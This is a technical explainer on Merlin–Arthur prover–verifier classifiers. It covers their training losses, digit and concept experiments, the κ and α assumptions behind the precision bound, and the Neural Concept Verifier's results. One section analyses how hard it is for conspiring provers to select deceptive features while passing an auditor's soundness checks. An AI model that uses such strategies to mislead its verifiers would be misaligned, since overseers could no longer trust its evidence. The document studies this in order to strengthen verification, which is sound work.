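The theorems apply regardless of how the players were obtained, so training can use any method that works. Wäldchen and colleagues compare this with ordinary deep learning, where no theory guarantees that training will produce an accurate classifier, so developers measure accuracy on test data. In the game, they measure completeness and soundness instead.

In the implementation, a feature is a mask s that keeps at most k pixels of an image. The program replaces the other pixels with a fixed grey value or with random values. Arthur is a convolutional network that gives a probability for each class and for "don't know". Write A(s·x)_c for the probability of the right class and A(s·x)_0 for the probability of "don't know". The two losses are

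L_Merlin = −log A(s·x)_c

L_Morgana = −log ( A(s·x)_0 + A(s·x)_c ).

Merlin looks for the mask that makes the first loss as small as possible, and Morgana looks for the mask that makes the second as large as possible. Arthur is trained to lower a weighted sum of both,

(1 − γ) L_Merlin + γ L_Morgana,

where the first term uses Merlin's mask and the second uses Morgana's. In the digit experiments γ is 0.75, so that soundness counts three times as much as completeness.

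Suppose Arthur sees Merlin's mask from a boat picture and gives 0.6 to "boat", 0.1 to "island" and 0.3 to "don't know". With natural logarithms, the first loss is −log 0.6 ≈ 0.51. For Morgana's mask from the same picture, he gives 0.05 to "boat", 0.35 to "island" and 0.6 to "don't know", so the second loss is −log(0.05 + 0.6) ≈ 0.43. Arthur can reduce the second loss to zero by moving the 0.35 from "island" to "don't know". If he also responds to Merlin's mask with more "don't know", the first loss rises. To keep both losses low, he has to tell the two masks apart by what they show.

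Training starts with an Arthur who has learned to classify whole images, and then repeats the following steps:

1. Merlin and Morgana each select a mask for every image in a small batch. Both receive the true label along with the image.
2. Arthur's network is adjusted to lower the weighted sum on the masked images.
3. If the provers are networks, Merlin's is adjusted to lower his loss and Morgana's to raise hers.
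4. After each pass through the data, Arthur also trains on the unmasked images.

Completeness measures how well Arthur can recognise the class from evidence picked by Merlin. Because Merlin is given the label, this is not the same as accuracy on unlabelled images.

The provers come in two forms. One is an optimiser that searches for a mask separately for each image. It uses the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which starts from a provisional mask and repeatedly moves it towards the k-pixel mask expected to give the greatest improvement, for up to 200 steps. The other is a U-Net, a network design known from image segmentation, the task of marking out regions in an image. The U-Net learns a general rule from the training images and applies it to new ones, giving every pixel a value. The program then keeps the k pixels with the highest values.

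These min–max games are hard to train. When Arthur becomes difficult to fool, training a U-Net as Morgana tends to break down. If Arthur later develops a weakness, the U-Net needs time to recover, whereas an optimiser finds the weakness immediately. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore also tried a hybrid, with a U-Net as Merlin and an optimiser as Morgana. In another variant, they trained a separate U-Net for each class to convince Arthur of that class on any image. Merlin used the network for the true class, and Morgana used the most convincing of the others. This variant was considerably less stable, although they had expected it to be more stable.

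Unlike the analysis of Anil and colleagues, the bound does not require an equilibrium. If the players keep changing their strategies, the developer can stop at a moment when both error rates are low, and the theorem applies to the players as they are at that moment. (A careful developer would then measure the error rates again on fresh data, since the best of many snapshots on one test set owes part of its score to luck.)

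### Handwritten digits

MNIST is a collection of 28-by-28-pixel grey images of handwritten digits. The images are simple enough that several often share the same few pixel values, so Wäldchen and colleagues could estimate a selected feature's precision by finding other images that contain it and checking their labels. One feature that Merlin selected from a "4" occurred in 13 images, all of them fours, and one from a "2" occurred in 16 images, all of them twos. These samples are small, and a feature with a true precision of 0.8 would produce 13 matches out of 13 about once in eighteen tries.

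One experiment, on the digits 1 to 5, tested whether Morgana is needed at all. It compared two kinds of uncertainty. The first is how uncertain the class remains once somebody knows that an image contains the feature. The second is how uncertain it remains once somebody knows that Merlin *chose* the feature. If the second is much smaller, Merlin's choice is conveying the class, as with the sea and the sky. The second quantity is hard to measure, but Arthur's error rate P_e limits it through Fano's inequality, a standard result that connects errors with uncertainty. For C classes this gives a lower bound on the information that passes through the choice alone:

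I_coop = max( 0, H(class | feature) − H_b(P_e) − P_e log₂(C − 1) ).

In the sea and sky example, the feature leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the class and Arthur makes no errors, so I_coop is 1 bit. All the information about the class therefore comes from Merlin's choice of feature.

When Merlin and Arthur trained without Morgana, Arthur's error rate stayed low even for very small masks, although the features were uninformative. With Morgana included and a soundness error below 5%, I_coop fell to zero and Arthur made more errors on small masks. The extra errors are a good sign because the earlier accuracy came from the private code between Merlin and Arthur. But I_coop is only a lower bound, so a value of zero does not prove that Merlin's choice passes no information.

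The main experiment compared the theoretical bound with the estimated precision. The researchers arbitrarily picked two pairs of digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9, and used masks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 pixels. The largest mask covers about 8% of an image. Computing the bound required the measured error rates and an assumption about κ and α. Wäldchen and colleagues have published their code, including a script that calculates the bound and the precision for a trained set of players.

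The bound was close to the estimated precision for large masks but far below it for small ones, where results also varied more across the ten training runs. One reason is that when a few pixels are not enough to separate the digits, Arthur tends to stop recognising one of them. Suppose, for example, that he recognises 98% of the twos but only 10% of the fours. The theory uses the error rate of the worse class, so ε_c is 0.9 and the bound cannot exceed 0.1, however informative Merlin's features are. The researchers considered training Arthur to treat both classes equally, but this is difficult because a small batch of images is not enough to measure his completeness over the whole data set.

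A loose bound therefore means that the two error rates can't establish that the features are good, not that the features are bad. On data more complicated than MNIST, there would be no direct count to use instead.

The bound was tightest when both provers were of the same kind, either two optimisers or two U-Nets. It was looser in the hybrid set-up, because Merlin had to rely on a general rule while Morgana could search for a weakness in each test image. But the good result for two U-Nets may be misleading. If Morgana was a real threat, giving soundness more weight in Arthur's training should have raised his error rate, as it did in the other set-ups, but here it did not. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that the U-Nets may not have produced high-quality masks. Morgana's U-Net also learned with steps a hundred times smaller than Merlin's. A low soundness error against an adversary who may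 be weak is weaker evidence than the same error against an optimiser, and α is supposed to capture that difference.

### Information about the class

The theorems bound how much information the selected features carry about the true class in a given data distribution, but they do not address causation. For example, if Merlin sends the copyright tag from horse photographs and no other class has the tag, the guarantee still holds. A person can, however, see the tag among the selected features and object to it.

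The bound also does not cover how Merlin makes its selection. Merlin may be a large neural network that reads the whole image, and why it selected the hull rather than the sail remains unknown.

An image may contain more than one informative feature. A boat picture may contain a hull and a sail, each sufficient to identify the class, and Merlin needs to send only one of them. Wäldchen and colleagues describe informative features as a first level of interpretation, not a full explanation of a decision. They suggest using several Arthurs joined by a logical formula. With two Arthurs joined by "or", for example, Merlin would have to send two masks that do not overlap, and a developer could learn whether each part of the image is enough by itself.

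## Which assumptions does the guarantee need, and can they be checked?

A developer can use test data to measure three of the five quantities in the bound: the error rates ε_c and ε_s and the class imbalance B. Turan and colleagues concede that there is no general way to estimate the other two, the asymmetric feature correlation κ and Morgana's relative success rate α.

### One fish or many fruit

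Wäldchen and colleagues explain κ with an imaginary set of 14 pictures of fish and fruit. The class "one fish or many fruit" has one picture for each of six different fish and one picture of six different fruits together. The class "one fruit or many fish" has one picture for each of the six fruits and one picture of all six fish together.

Merlin sends a fish from pictures in the first class and a fruit from pictures in the second, and Arthur names the class that goes with the item he receives. This works on the twelve pictures that show a single item, where Morgana has nothing misleading to send. It fails on the other two. In the first class, the picture with six fruits contains no fish for Merlin to send, and Morgana can send any of the fruits to make Arthur name the wrong class. In the second class, the picture with six fish contains no fruit for Merlin to send, and Morgana can mislead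 Arthur with any of the fish. The completeness and soundness errors are therefore both 1/7.

Yet no single feature is informative, because the theory counts each kind of fish as a separate feature. A trout, for example, occurs in two pictures, alone in one class and with the other fish in the other class, so its precision is 0.5. A person who groups all fish together would find the group informative, since six of the seven pictures with a fish belong to one class. A set of features can therefore be informative even when none of its members is.

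In this data set κ is 6, because each fish belongs to a group of six that is spread over six pictures in one class and packed into one picture in the other. The bound then gives an average precision of at least 0.36, which is true but weak. Ignoring κ by setting it to 1 would give a false lower bound of 0.71.

The example becomes more extreme with n fish and n fruits. Both errors are 1/(n + 1), κ is n, and the bound is 1/2 − 1/(n + 1).

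| Fish and fruits of each kind (n) | Both errors | True average precision | Bound with κ = n | Result if κ is wrongly set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14.3% | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| 99 | 1% | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.499 | 0.998 |

The bound is asymptotically tight, meaning that the gap between it and the true precision shrinks towards zero as n grows. A better proof therefore could not remove κ. The pictures also defeat the third player of Yu and colleagues, which sees only what the selector leaves out, because removing the fish from a picture of one fish leaves the picture empty.

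### The definition of κ

Take any set of features F, and let F* be all the inputs that contain at least one of them. For a feature z in F and a class l, Wäldchen and colleagues define

κ_l(z, F) = P(z ⊆ x | x ∈ F*, x in the other class) / P(z ⊆ x | x ∈ F*, x in class l).

If F is the six fish and class l is "one fish or many fruit", then six class l pictures contain a fish, and one of those six shows a trout. Only one picture in the other class contains a fish, and that fish is a trout. The ratio is therefore 1 divided by 1/6, or 6.

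The full definition is

κ = max over l, max over F, of E_y [ max over z ∈ F with z ⊆ y of κ_l(z, F) ],

where y is a random input from class l that contains a member of F. In words, take the worst feature of F in each such input, average the ratios over the inputs, and then pick the class and the feature set that make this average as large as possible.

κ is a maximum over every possible set of features, but the proof of the bound applies it only to the features Merlin uses to convince Arthur. Even a very large κ does no harm if Merlin never finds the features that cause it. A developer could therefore try to show either that κ is small or that Merlin is unlikely to exploit it.

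### Counting the features in an input

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ cannot exceed K, the largest number of features that any one input contains. This is because, as in the fish example, packing features together in one class raises κ, but a single image can hold only a limited number of them.

How useful this is depends on what counts as a feature. If Merlin may only send square patches of a fixed size, an image with d pixels contains about d of them, one for each position. A handwritten digit from MNIST has 784 pixels, so κ is at most about 784. Even with κ at 784 and ε_c at 5%, guaranteeing an average precision of 0.85 would require a soundness error of about one in 7,800 inputs.

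If Merlin may send any set of pixels, K is about 2^d, which has 237 digits for MNIST. Even if he may send only four of the 784 pixels, K is about 15.6 billion. The MNIST experiments allowed such free choices of pixels, so the proven bound on κ gives no usable guarantee there.

κ can actually be exponentially large. Wäldchen and colleagues describe a data set in which one class contains an entirely red image and the other contains every image with exactly m red pixels. The red image shares a feature with each of them. For images of only 4 by 4 pixels and m = 8, κ is 12,870.

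Real data may be far more benign. In their MNIST comparison, Wäldchen and colleagues assumed that κ and α are both of order one. The resulting bound always stayed below the estimated precision, which they take as evidence for this assumption. A bound above the estimate would have refuted the assumption, but for small masks the bound was so low that almost any estimate would have exceeded it. They also call for more extensive tests on other data.

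### Is a large κ hard to exploit?

Wäldchen and colleagues also conjectured that when κ is hard to compute, Merlin will find it hard to exploit. Wäldchen (2023), in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*, proved a version of this. (The "certificates" in the title are the features that Merlin sends.)

The paper considers a Merlin and an Arthur who conspire to use features with the lowest possible average precision while keeping completeness and soundness above set levels. Only one class matters, so Arthur either accepts a feature as evidence for that class or rejects it. The paper assumes that Morgana plays perfectly.

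The proof shows that anyone who could solve this problem could also solve densest k-subgraph, a known hard problem. A graph here is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines, and the task is to choose k points with as many lines among them as possible. Wäldchen translates a graph into a data set as follows:

1. Each point becomes one input outside the class.
2. Each line becomes two inputs inside the class, which share two features. The honest feature occurs in no other input, so its precision is 1. The deceptive feature also occurs in the two outside inputs that stand for the ends of the line, so its precision is 1/2.
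3. The completeness requirement is so strict that Arthur must accept everything Merlin sends.
4. The soundness requirement allows Morgana to succeed on at most k outside inputs.

Merlin wants to send the deceptive feature for as many lines as he can, but those lines may touch only k points in total. His best strategy is therefore to find the k points with the most lines between them.

Suppose points A, B and C form a triangle, a fourth point D is joined only to C, and k is 3. Merlin can send deceptive features for the three sides of the triangle, which expose only A, B and C, but he has to be honest about the line to D. Six of the eight inputs in the class yield a feature with a precision of 0.5 and the other two yield a feature with a precision of 1, so the average is 0.625. The triangle is easy to see in a graph this small, but the search can be prohibitive in a large one.

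Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide in every case how far the conspirators can lower the precision. A stronger result is that, for any ε > 0, no such algorithm can guarantee an approximation within a factor better than m^(1/8 − ε) of the worst possible shortfall in precision, where m is the number of features.

The stronger result depends on the Dense-versus-Random conjecture, which says that a random graph is hard to distinguish from one that hides an unusually dense part, for certain sizes and densities. *Detecting High Log-Densities* (Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues, 2010) gives an algorithm for densest k-subgraph that comes within a factor of about n^(1/4) of the optimum on n points, and the conjecture implies that no fast algorithm can do substantially better. The exponent falls from 1/4 to 1/8 because the number of lines, and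 therefore the number of features, can grow with the square of the number of points.

Nobody has proved the conjecture, but researchers still build on it. *An n^(0.3+ε)-Approximation for Steiner k-Forest* (2026) uses it to derive limits for other graph problems. As supporting evidence, the paper cites Jones and others, who showed that sum-of-squares, a strong general family of optimisation methods, can fail to distinguish a random graph from one with a much denser part than the random graph could contain.

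A factor of m^(1/8) is modest. For a million features it is about 5.6, ignoring constants the theorem leaves open. If the worst possible selection has an average precision of 0.5, and so a shortfall of 0.5, the theorem still allows a fast algorithm that is guaranteed to find a selection with a shortfall of about 0.09.

Wäldchen also studies conspirators who fix a low precision and try to make soundness look as good as possible, which is closer to deceiving an auditor. In this case the factor improves to m^(1/4 − ε), but the proof needs a stronger version of the conjecture, for graphs whose lines can join more than two points.

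Several gaps remain between these theorems and a trained classifier. The error rates measure the precision of Merlin's features as a set, for example 99%, but the average precision of the individual features can lie anywhere between that and the worst case. Wäldchen notes that the worst-case shortfall in precision can exceed the observable one by a factor of order m. Keeping Merlin a factor of m^(1/8) away from the worst case still leaves the shortfall far from what the auditor observes.

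More importantly, the theorems concern only the hardest data sets, so they do not rule out a fast algorithm for deception on the data at hand. In the fish-and-fruit pictures, the deception requires no search. Wäldchen notes that classification is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet trained networks do it well on real data. He leaves open how hard deception is on average and what the graph of inputs and features looks like for real data sets.

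He nevertheless concludes that Merlin's features will be "far from uninformative". The theorems do not establish this for a particular data set. A better reason for optimism is that the players' strategy, learned from training data, must also work on test data, which excludes intricate pixel sets that happen to fit the training images. Ordinary training also does not reward low precision, so an honest developer's Merlin would arrive at a low-precision strategy only by chance. Both points are plausible, but neither gives a value for κ.

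### How strong is Morgana?

The relative success rate α corrects for an adversary who overlooks things. Let F_l* be the inputs of either class that contain a feature with which Merlin convinces Arthur of class l. Then

α = min over l of P(Morgana convinces Arthur of l | x ∈ F_l*, x in the other class) / P(Merlin convinces Arthur of l | x ∈ F_l*, x in class l).

In an invented example, Merlin always succeeds by sending the hull from boat pictures, and 40 out of 1,000 island pictures also show a hull. Morgana finds the hull in only 10 of those 40. The developer measures a soundness error of 1%, but α is 10/40 = 0.25. The bound divides the error by α, which gives 4%, the error the developer would have measured if Morgana had found all 40 hulls.

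Morgana only has to be about as reliable as Merlin at finding the features he uses; she does not have to find every weakness in Arthur. But calculating α in this example requires knowing about the 30 hulls she missed. With simple data, a developer could search every test input for every feature that Merlin has sent. In photographs, patches almost never recur exactly, so that search would find nothing even if hulls were common.

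Exhaustive search solves the problem where feasible, because a Morgana who tries every feature has an α of at least 1. Wäldchen and colleagues give the example of the UCI Census Income data, which describes each person by 14 attributes, such as education and weekly working hours. There are 3,432 ways to choose seven of the 14. If Merlin may also send fewer than seven, the total is 9,908, which is few enough to try on every person in the test set. By contrast, an MNIST image has about 35 quadrillion sets of seven pixels.

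Exhaustive search provides the perfect Morgana that the first Merlin–Arthur theorem requires, and that theorem guarantees perfect precision on most of the data without involving κ. Exhaustive search does not determine κ, though, since the proven limit for the census data is still in the thousands.

Random search lies between exhaustive search and a trained network. If an input contains K features, only one of which would fool Arthur, n random tries find it with a probability of about n/K as long as n is much smaller than K. (Wäldchen and colleagues print this fraction as K/n.) A thousand tries among 9,908 attribute sets would therefore guarantee an α of only about 0.1.

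For neural provers, the usual argument is that α should be close to 1 if Morgana's algorithm is at least as powerful as Merlin's. Turan and colleagues give both the same architecture for this reason, but call it heuristic evidence and do not estimate α. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a case where equal power is not enough:

- In one class, every image has exactly k non-zero pixels, whose values add up to a number s. Merlin sends all k of them.
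- For each of these images, the other class has an image that contains the same k values at the same positions, but all its remaining pixels are non-zero too. From these images Merlin sends any k + 1 pixels.
- Arthur names the first class if the values add up to s and the second if he receives k + 1 pixels. Otherwise he abstains.

Arthur is always right with Merlin's help, although the features from the first class are uninformative. To fool him, Morgana would have to find k pixels in a full image that add up to s, which is the NP-hard subset-sum problem. Merlin doesn't have to solve this problem because his images contain only the right pixels. The same algorithm can therefore succeed for Merlin and fail for Morgana, depending on what else is in the image. Wäldchen and colleagues expect this effect to be weak in most real data, but they have not measured it.

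### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack by Morgana is conclusive, since anyone can check that Arthur named the wrong class. But a failed attack does not prove that no attack exists, because the search may have stopped too early or Morgana's network may have learned a poor rule for selecting features. Measured soundness error is therefore a lower bound on the error that a perfect adversary would cause on the same inputs. Turan and colleagues accordingly describe their soundness scores as robustness against the Morgana they trained, not against every possible choice of features.

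Wäldchen and colleagues compare soundness with robustness to adversarial examples, which are inputs with pixel values changed so slightly that people notice nothing but the classifier changes its answer. Morgana instead leaves the visible pixels unchanged and hides most of the image. In both cases, a good classifier should not switch to a wrong class. If Morgana hides part of a boat, the classifier should not answer "island", and if she hides the whole boat, it should at most answer "don't know".

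Researchers either measure robustness to adversarial examples empirically or certify it. Empirical robustness is the share of inputs on which particular attacks fail, so a stronger attack can lower it. Certified robustness is the share of inputs for which a proof shows that no alteration up to a stated size can succeed. Soundness measured against a trained Morgana is empirical. Exhaustive search over the census attributes would certify soundness for the people tested, because it tries every selection. For large images, certification would require a proof that no permitted mask makes Arthur name a wrong class. The Merlin–Arthur theorems do not provide this proof and instead assume a value for α.

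### Measured and assumed terms

Even the measurable terms come with some uncertainty. Wäldchen and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, to show how far the true error rates may exceed the measured ones. For N test inputs per class and a permitted failure probability η, the margin is

√( ln(4/η) / 2N ).

With 1,000 inputs per class and η = 5%, the margin from Hoeffding's inequality is 4.7 percentage points. If the measured errors are 5% for completeness and 1% for soundness, the true errors could be as high as 9.7% and 5.7%. The guaranteed precision then drops from 0.94 to 0.84 if κ/α is 1, and from 0.85 to 0.52 if it is 10. Hoeffding's inequality is loose for small error rates, so a tighter bound would recover part of the loss. These statistical corrections don't help if the test data is unrepresentative.

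Developers can also check the theory's assumption that each input has one true class, provided that inputs repeat in the data. For example, Wäldchen and colleagues found that about 0.6% of the census data points violate this assumption when the task is to predict income, because people with identical attributes have different incomes.

| Term | How a developer can obtain it | What has to be taken on trust |
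|---|---|---|
| Completeness error ε_c | Count Arthur's failures on Merlin's features | The test inputs are representative |
| Soundness error ε_s | Count Morgana's successes | The test inputs are representative |
| Class imbalance B | Count the labels | The test inputs are representative |
| Relative success rate α | Search exhaustively, if there are few possible features | Otherwise, that Morgana searches about as well as Merlin |
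| Asymmetric feature correlation κ | Count the features per input, which usually gives a limit too high to help | Merlin's features are not bunched into a few inputs of the wrong class |

A developer can also work backwards and state how large κ/α can get before the guarantee fails. If the classes are equally common and the true errors are 5% and 1%, average precision is at least 0.8 when κ/α is at most about 17, and at least 0.5 when κ/α is at most about 78.

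## Does the method still work when it selects concepts instead of pixels?

Pixel masks make poor evidence for photographs, because provers have trouble learning to find good masks in large images and because a mask, like a heatmap, does not show which property of a region mattered. Turan and colleagues therefore let the provers select concepts in the Neural Concept Verifier, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Merlin picks a few entries from a list of concept values, and Arthur decides the class from those entries alone.

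Selecting concepts instead of pixels makes the prover–verifier game far more accurate on photographs. However, at the published error rates, the Merlin–Arthur bound gives a useful guarantee for simple rendered scenes but not for photographs.

### From an image to a decision

The system classifies an image in three steps:

1. A concept extractor, trained beforehand and frozen during the game, turns the image into a concept encoding.
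2. Merlin, a neural network, reads the whole encoding and gives every concept a score. The program keeps a fixed number of concepts with the largest scores and sets all other entries to zero.
3. Arthur, another network, reads what is left and names a class or abstains.

Morgana works like Merlin, but she takes part only in training and in measuring soundness.

The provers here do not receive the true label, unlike those in the digit experiments of Wäldchen and colleagues. Merlin has to infer the class from the encoding, so completeness is the ordinary accuracy of Merlin and Arthur together and is comparable with the accuracy of other classifiers.

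For the CLEVR-Hans scenes, the extractor comes from *Neural Concept Binder* (2024). It assigns each object to a slot and divides the slot into blocks that encode the object's properties. It then compares each block with stored examples and replaces the block with the symbol of the best match. Each scene becomes 64 discrete entries, of which Merlin sends 12. Different properties of an object are in different blocks, so the selected entries can show which property Arthur received.

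For photographs, the extractor uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained to place an image and its caption close together in a shared space. The concepts are the 10,000 most frequent one- and two-word phrases in LAION, a large collection of captioned web images. Each concept value measures how similar the image is to one phrase. Merlin sends 32 of these values.

Turan and colleagues first train Arthur on complete encodings, then alternate between training the provers and training Arthur. Ordinary training cannot work through the all-or-nothing selection of the top 32 concepts, because a tiny change in a score usually leaves the selection unchanged. The provers therefore learn with soft masks. Suppose Merlin scores three concepts 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 and may send two. While Merlin trains, Arthur receives all three values, multiplied by 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. When Arthur trains, he receives the first two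 values in full and a zero in place of the third.

Arthur again minimises a weighted sum of Merlin's and Morgana's losses, with a weight γ of at most 0.5 on Morgana's. Morgana's loss is the same one that Wäldchen and colleagues used, although it is written differently, with a target that switches between the true class and "don't know" and an additional correction term.

With soft masks, Morgana learns to fool an Arthur who sees a faint version of every concept, but the soundness score measures how often she fools an Arthur who sees only 32 concepts. Merlin faces the same mismatch between training and evaluation, but Arthur learns to understand his selections and to resist Morgana's. Turan and colleagues leave stable training on hard masks to future work.

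### Why a linear classifier can fail

In *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of concept bottleneck models, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) credit these models with "explicit and inspectable reasoning". A model's last step is easiest to inspect when it is a linear classifier, which multiplies each concept value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. However, a linear classifier cannot represent some simple rules.

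The standard example is exclusive or (XOR). Let a be 1 if an image contains an orange square and 0 otherwise, and let b be the same for a blue circle. An image belongs to class one if it contains exactly one of the two. A linear classifier that names class one whenever w₁a + w₂b + t is positive would have to satisfy four conditions:

- Neither shape: t ≤ 0
- Only the orange square: w₁ + t > 0
- Only the blue circle: w₂ + t > 0
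- Both shapes: w₁ + w₂ + t ≤ 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2t > 0. Adding the other two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2t ≤ 0, so no choice of weights can satisfy both.

Turan and colleagues tried a task of this kind on 5,000 generated scenes of one to four shapes, with perfect concept values. A linear classifier reached 76.6% accuracy, and a small network with one hidden layer reached 95.3%. When the task was to recognise scenes with exactly one blue shape, the figures were 67.7% and 98.2%. (Their other example, an illness that requires three of five symptoms, is within reach of a linear classifier, which can give each symptom a weight of 1 and set the threshold at 2.5.)

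A developer could also add the concept "exactly one blue shape" to the list, and a linear classifier would then succeed. Turan and colleagues reply that concepts tailored to one task are harder to detect, harder to understand and of little use for other tasks.

When Arthur is nonlinear, people can read which concepts he received but not how he combined them. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (2024) avoids this problem with a neural network that selects one rule from a memory of learned logic rules. The model then evaluates that rule symbolically, so people can check the rules before anyone uses it.

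### Accuracy

The experiments cover three collections of photographs: ImageNet (1.2 million images in 1,000 classes), CIFAR-100 (60,000 very small images in 100 classes) and COCOLogic (whose classes follow logical rules). The CLEVR-Hans scenes in this comparison contain no shortcuts. ResNet is a widely used convolutional network that classifies images directly from their pixels, and the pixel game is a Merlin–Arthur classifier that selects pixels. The figures are mean percentages, with soundness in brackets where it applies.

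| Data set | ResNet | Linear bottleneck model | Nonlinear bottleneck model | Pixel game | Neural Concept Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.01 | 68.59 | 69.02 | 35.06 (99.65) | 67.04 (99.94) |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.45 | 75.42 | 79.29 | 15.27 (96.31) | 83.32 (99.99) |
| COCOLogic | 65.80 | 58.84 | 70.09 | 42.57 (97.70) | 75.42 (97.87) |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 97.87 | 95.44 | 98.13 | 96.59 (99.99) | 98.92 (100.00) |
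| CLEVR-Hans7 | 98.71 | 89.12 | 97.83 | 97.61 (99.88) | 97.89 (100.00) |

On photographs, selecting concepts is between 32 and 68 points more accurate than selecting pixels. Training on ImageNet was also much faster, taking about five hours with precomputed concept encodings, compared with about three days for the pixel game. But larger masks might have narrowed the accuracy gap. In the pixel game, Merlin could send only 3% of the pixels in a CIFAR-100 image and 2% in an ImageNet image, compared with 9% in a CLEVR-Hans scene, where the pixel game did well.

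Arthur scored higher than ResNet and the bottleneck models on CIFAR-100 and COCOLogic, but not because of the game. The bottleneck models received sparse encodings that describe each photograph with few phrases, while Merlin could choose from all 10,000 similarities. It is fairer to compare Arthur with himself before the provers joined, when he still saw every similarity and his accuracy was 85.96% on CIFAR-100, 81.39% on COCOLogic and 77.07% on ImageNet. Restricting him to 32 concepts and defending him against Morgana lowered his accuracy by about 3, 6 and 10 points.

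On CLEVR-Hans, all the concept models share one encoding, and the game did not reduce accuracy. Nearly all of the large gain over the linear model on CLEVR-Hans7 comes from the nonlinear classifier, which reached 97.83% accuracy without any provers.

The number of concepts matters more on photographs than on rendered scenes. On ImageNet, completeness rises from 55.96% with 4 concepts to 69.03% with 64, whereas on CLEVR-Hans3 it is already 97.69% with 4 of the 64 concepts. Training can also fail. With 8 concepts on CIFAR-100, completeness averaged 71.20% over ten runs with a standard deviation of 22 points, so at least one run must have scored far below the average.

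Turan and colleagues list the five most frequently selected concepts for each of six ImageNet classes. For "cowboy hat" they are "fedora", "cowgirl", "rodeo", "southwestern" and "boots". For "candle" they are "candle", "candles", "advent", "yen" and "cover", which are less convincing. The researchers chose these classes as illustrations and say that the quality of the selections varies across the other classes. A linear bottleneck model with the same vocabulary picked similar words.

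The Neural Concept Verifier paper also reports 51.76% accuracy on CIFAR-100 for Deep Concept Reasoning, a design with readable logic rules. But that model's image network was trained from scratch, while the Neural Concept Verifier used the pretrained CLIP model, so the gap between them is weak evidence of how much readable rules reduce accuracy.

### Soundness and abstention

An Arthur who always abstains is perfectly sound but useless. The Arthur trained in the pixel game on ImageNet comes close to this, with a soundness of 99.65% but the right class named for only 35.06% of images.

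If Arthur names a wrong class when he receives one of Merlin's masks, Morgana could succeed by sending the same mask from the same image. If she misses no such opportunity, Arthur can be wrong on Merlin's masks for at most 0.35% of images and must abstain on the remaining 64.6%. The alternative is that he often names wrong classes on Merlin's masks and Morgana overlooks them, in which case the soundness score is too high.

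The same reasoning applies to the Neural Concept Verifier. On ImageNet, Arthur fails on 33% of Merlin's selections, while the soundness error is only 0.06%. So either he abstains in almost all of these failures or Morgana misses many easy attacks. Turan and colleagues do not report how many of the failures are abstentions. Arthur's training does not reward him for abstaining on Merlin's selections, so it would not be surprising if many of the failures were wrong answers. Developers can check this with no extra effort by counting every wrong answer on Merlin's selections as a success for Morgana.

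There is evidence that Morgana can find weaknesses in Arthur when they are common. When Turan and colleagues gave Morgana's loss no weight in Arthur's training, completeness stayed high, but soundness fell to 37.9% on CIFAR-100, 51.8% on COCOLogic and 10.4% on ImageNet. Soundness recovered once the loss had some weight. Morgana can therefore exploit an Arthur trained without this loss, but the experiment does not show how many weaknesses Morgana misses when Arthur is trained with it.

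### The bound at the published error rates

Turan and colleagues extend the two-class Merlin–Arthur theorems to more than two classes by comparing each class with all the others combined. They do not calculate the resulting bounds, but one can estimate them roughly from the published averages by assuming that every class has the same error rates.

On CLEVR-Hans3, the completeness error is 1.08% and the soundness error is zero. The zero soundness error removes κ and α from the formula, so the average precision is at least 0.989. Each class makes up a third of the scenes, so whether a scene belongs to a given class has an entropy of 0.92 bits. The binary entropy of 0.989 is about 0.09 bits, so the selected concepts carry at least 0.83 of those 0.92 bits of information about the class.

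This result is strong, and it remains reasonably strong when errors are uneven across classes. If all of Arthur's failures fell on one class, that class would have a completeness error of 3.24%, and its guarantee would still be 0.71 bits.

The zero is less reliable, because Morgana could fail every time for two reasons. Merlin's convincing selections may never occur in scenes of another class, which is ideal, or they may occur and Morgana missed all of them. In the second case, α is zero and the formula divides zero by zero.

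A sample can also miss a small error rate. With 750 test scenes per class, as in the original CLEVR-Hans3, zero successes are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4% at 95% confidence. At that rate, the guaranteed information again depends on κ and α. It is 0.81 bits if κ/α is 1, 0.63 bits if it is 10, and zero if it is 100.

The next table shows the same calculation for all five data sets. The calculation assumes that κ/α is 1 and that the classes are equally common, which is not true of COCOLogic.

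| Data set | Classes | Entropy of one class against the rest (bits) | Precision needed for any guarantee | Precision guaranteed | Information guaranteed (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 3 | 0.92 | above 0.667 | 0.989 | 0.83 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 7 | 0.59 | above 0.857 | 0.979 | 0.44 |
| COCOLogic | 10 | 0.47 | above 0.9 | 0.73 | none |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.08 | above 0.99 | 0.83 | none |
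| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.011 | above 0.999 | 0.67 | none |

A given image almost certainly does not belong to a given ImageNet class, so there is very little left to learn about whether it does. Merlin has an average precision of 0.998 even if he sends nothing. The bound must exceed 0.999 to guarantee any information, but it can never exceed completeness, which is 0.67.

A somewhat better classifier would not change this. A class would need a completeness above 99.9%, but ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so a single failure lowers completeness to 98%. Even a class with no failures in its 50 images could have a true error rate of almost 6%.

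An empty bound does not mean that Merlin's concepts are uninformative. Much of the problem comes from averaging over all images, nearly all of which belong to the opposing class. Counting within one class gives a more favourable picture:

1. Of a class's 50 validation images, Arthur gets about 33.5 right on average.
2. With a soundness error of 0.06%, Morgana succeeds on about 30 of the 50,000 validation images. If Arthur's wrong answers are spread evenly over the 1,000 classes, that is 0.03 images per class.
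3. If Morgana misses nothing, Merlin's convincing selections for the class therefore occur in about 33.5 images from the class and 0.03 from outside it. As a set, they have a precision of 99.9%.
4. With κ/α at 100, the 0.03 images count as 3, and the average precision of the individual selections is still about 92%.

This estimate follows the steps of the original proof but covers only the images that Arthur classifies correctly. It still depends on κ and α.

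### Counting selections instead of concepts

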